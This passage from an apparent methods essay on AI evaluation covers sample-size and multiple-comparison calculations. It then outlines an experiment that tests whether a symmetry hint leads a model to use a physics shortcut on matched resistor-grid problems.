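Correcting for many comparisons further raises the number of problems needed. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With the 14 comparisons in *PhySense*, detecting a 3-point effect takes about 3,100 problems instead of 1,740. *PolyRoute* (2026) uses a threshold of 1%, which would be right for five comparisons and requires about 2,600 problems. Holm's method is a little more lenient because it applies the full correction only to the strongest result, then relaxes the threshold for each result after it, stopping at the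 first failure. Evaluators can also avoid most of the increase by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

To show that an effect is negligible, and not just too small to detect, the evaluator has to decide beforehand how small counts as negligible. If the limit is 3 percentage points, the whole 90% confidence interval should lie between −3 and +3. When the true effect is zero and 20% of problems change outcome between prompts, the evaluator needs about 1,900 problems for an 80% chance that the interval falls within those limits.

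### A design for testing symmetry in physics

An experiment could start with 1,000 matched pairs of problems, where only one problem in each pair has a shortcut. The two problems can be almost identical. In the resistor grid, a reflection puts the centre node at V/2 because the third corner is also at V/2. If that corner is at V/3 instead, there are still 22 unknown voltages, but the reflection argument fails and the centre is below V/2. A model that still answers V/2 has used the shortcut where it doesn't work.

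Each problem would go to the model with four types of prompt:

| Prompt | Text added to the grid problem |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None |
| Method hint | Consider whether a symmetry of the circuit fixes any of the voltages. |
| Irrelevant hint | Consider whether the conservation of momentum fixes any of the velocities. |
| No-computation instruction | Argue from principles, and do not solve a system of equations. |

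The irrelevant hint has the same style as the method hint and is about as long, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of the method hint's idea. The difference between the irrelevant hint and the zero-shot prompt measures the effect of adding a sentence. Both problems in a pair need all four prompts, because a hint that appeared only with shortcut problems would reveal which problems have a shortcut.

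Every prompt should let the model answer in exact fractions, unlike those in *PhySense*, and let it say that it can't solve the problem. Evaluators should publish the full prompts so that readers can tell a vague hint from a specific one. They should also report the token limit and the number of replies it cut off.

With four wordings of each prompt and two runs of each wording, a model would write 64,000 replies. The main result would be the gain from the method hint over the irrelevant hint on shortcut problems, minus the same gain on the controls. If the replies vary as in the earlier example and the two members of a pair vary independently, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the experiment could detect a difference of about 3.3 points.

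To check whether a model followed a no-computation instruction, evaluators can look for calculation in the reply and, where available, the reasoning trace. Replies that break the instruction should stay in the main score. For example, a model might follow the instruction on 60 of 100 problems and get 54 of those right, but calculate on the other 40 and get 20 right. Counting only the replies that followed the instruction gives 90%, but the model may have followed it mainly on the easy problems. It is more informative to report that 74 replies gave the right answer, 60 followed the instruction and 54 did both.

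The answer and the method need separate scores. A program can mark the answer, while a judge who can't see the prompt labels the solution path and decides whether the argument is valid. Experts should check equal numbers of replies from each type of prompt, in case the judge reacts to the word "symmetry". The two scores together can then distinguish between several effects of the method hint:

| Change from the irrelevant hint to the method hint | Likely explanation |
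|---|---|
| More shortcuts, and more right answers only where the shortcut works | The model can use the idea but often doesn't find it unaided |
| More shortcuts, but no more right answers where the shortcut works | The model is no more reliable with the shortcut than with its usual method |
| The same methods, but more right answers on both kinds of problem | The model works more carefully |
| More shortcuts and fewer right answers on the controls | The model uses the idea where it fails |

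Writing 1,000 pairs by hand would be slow, so evaluators would probably have a program fill in templates with different numbers. If the program made 20 pairs from each of 50 templates, a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template would raise the smallest detectable difference from 3.3 points to about 5.6. Writing more templates would therefore help much more than generating more problems from each one.
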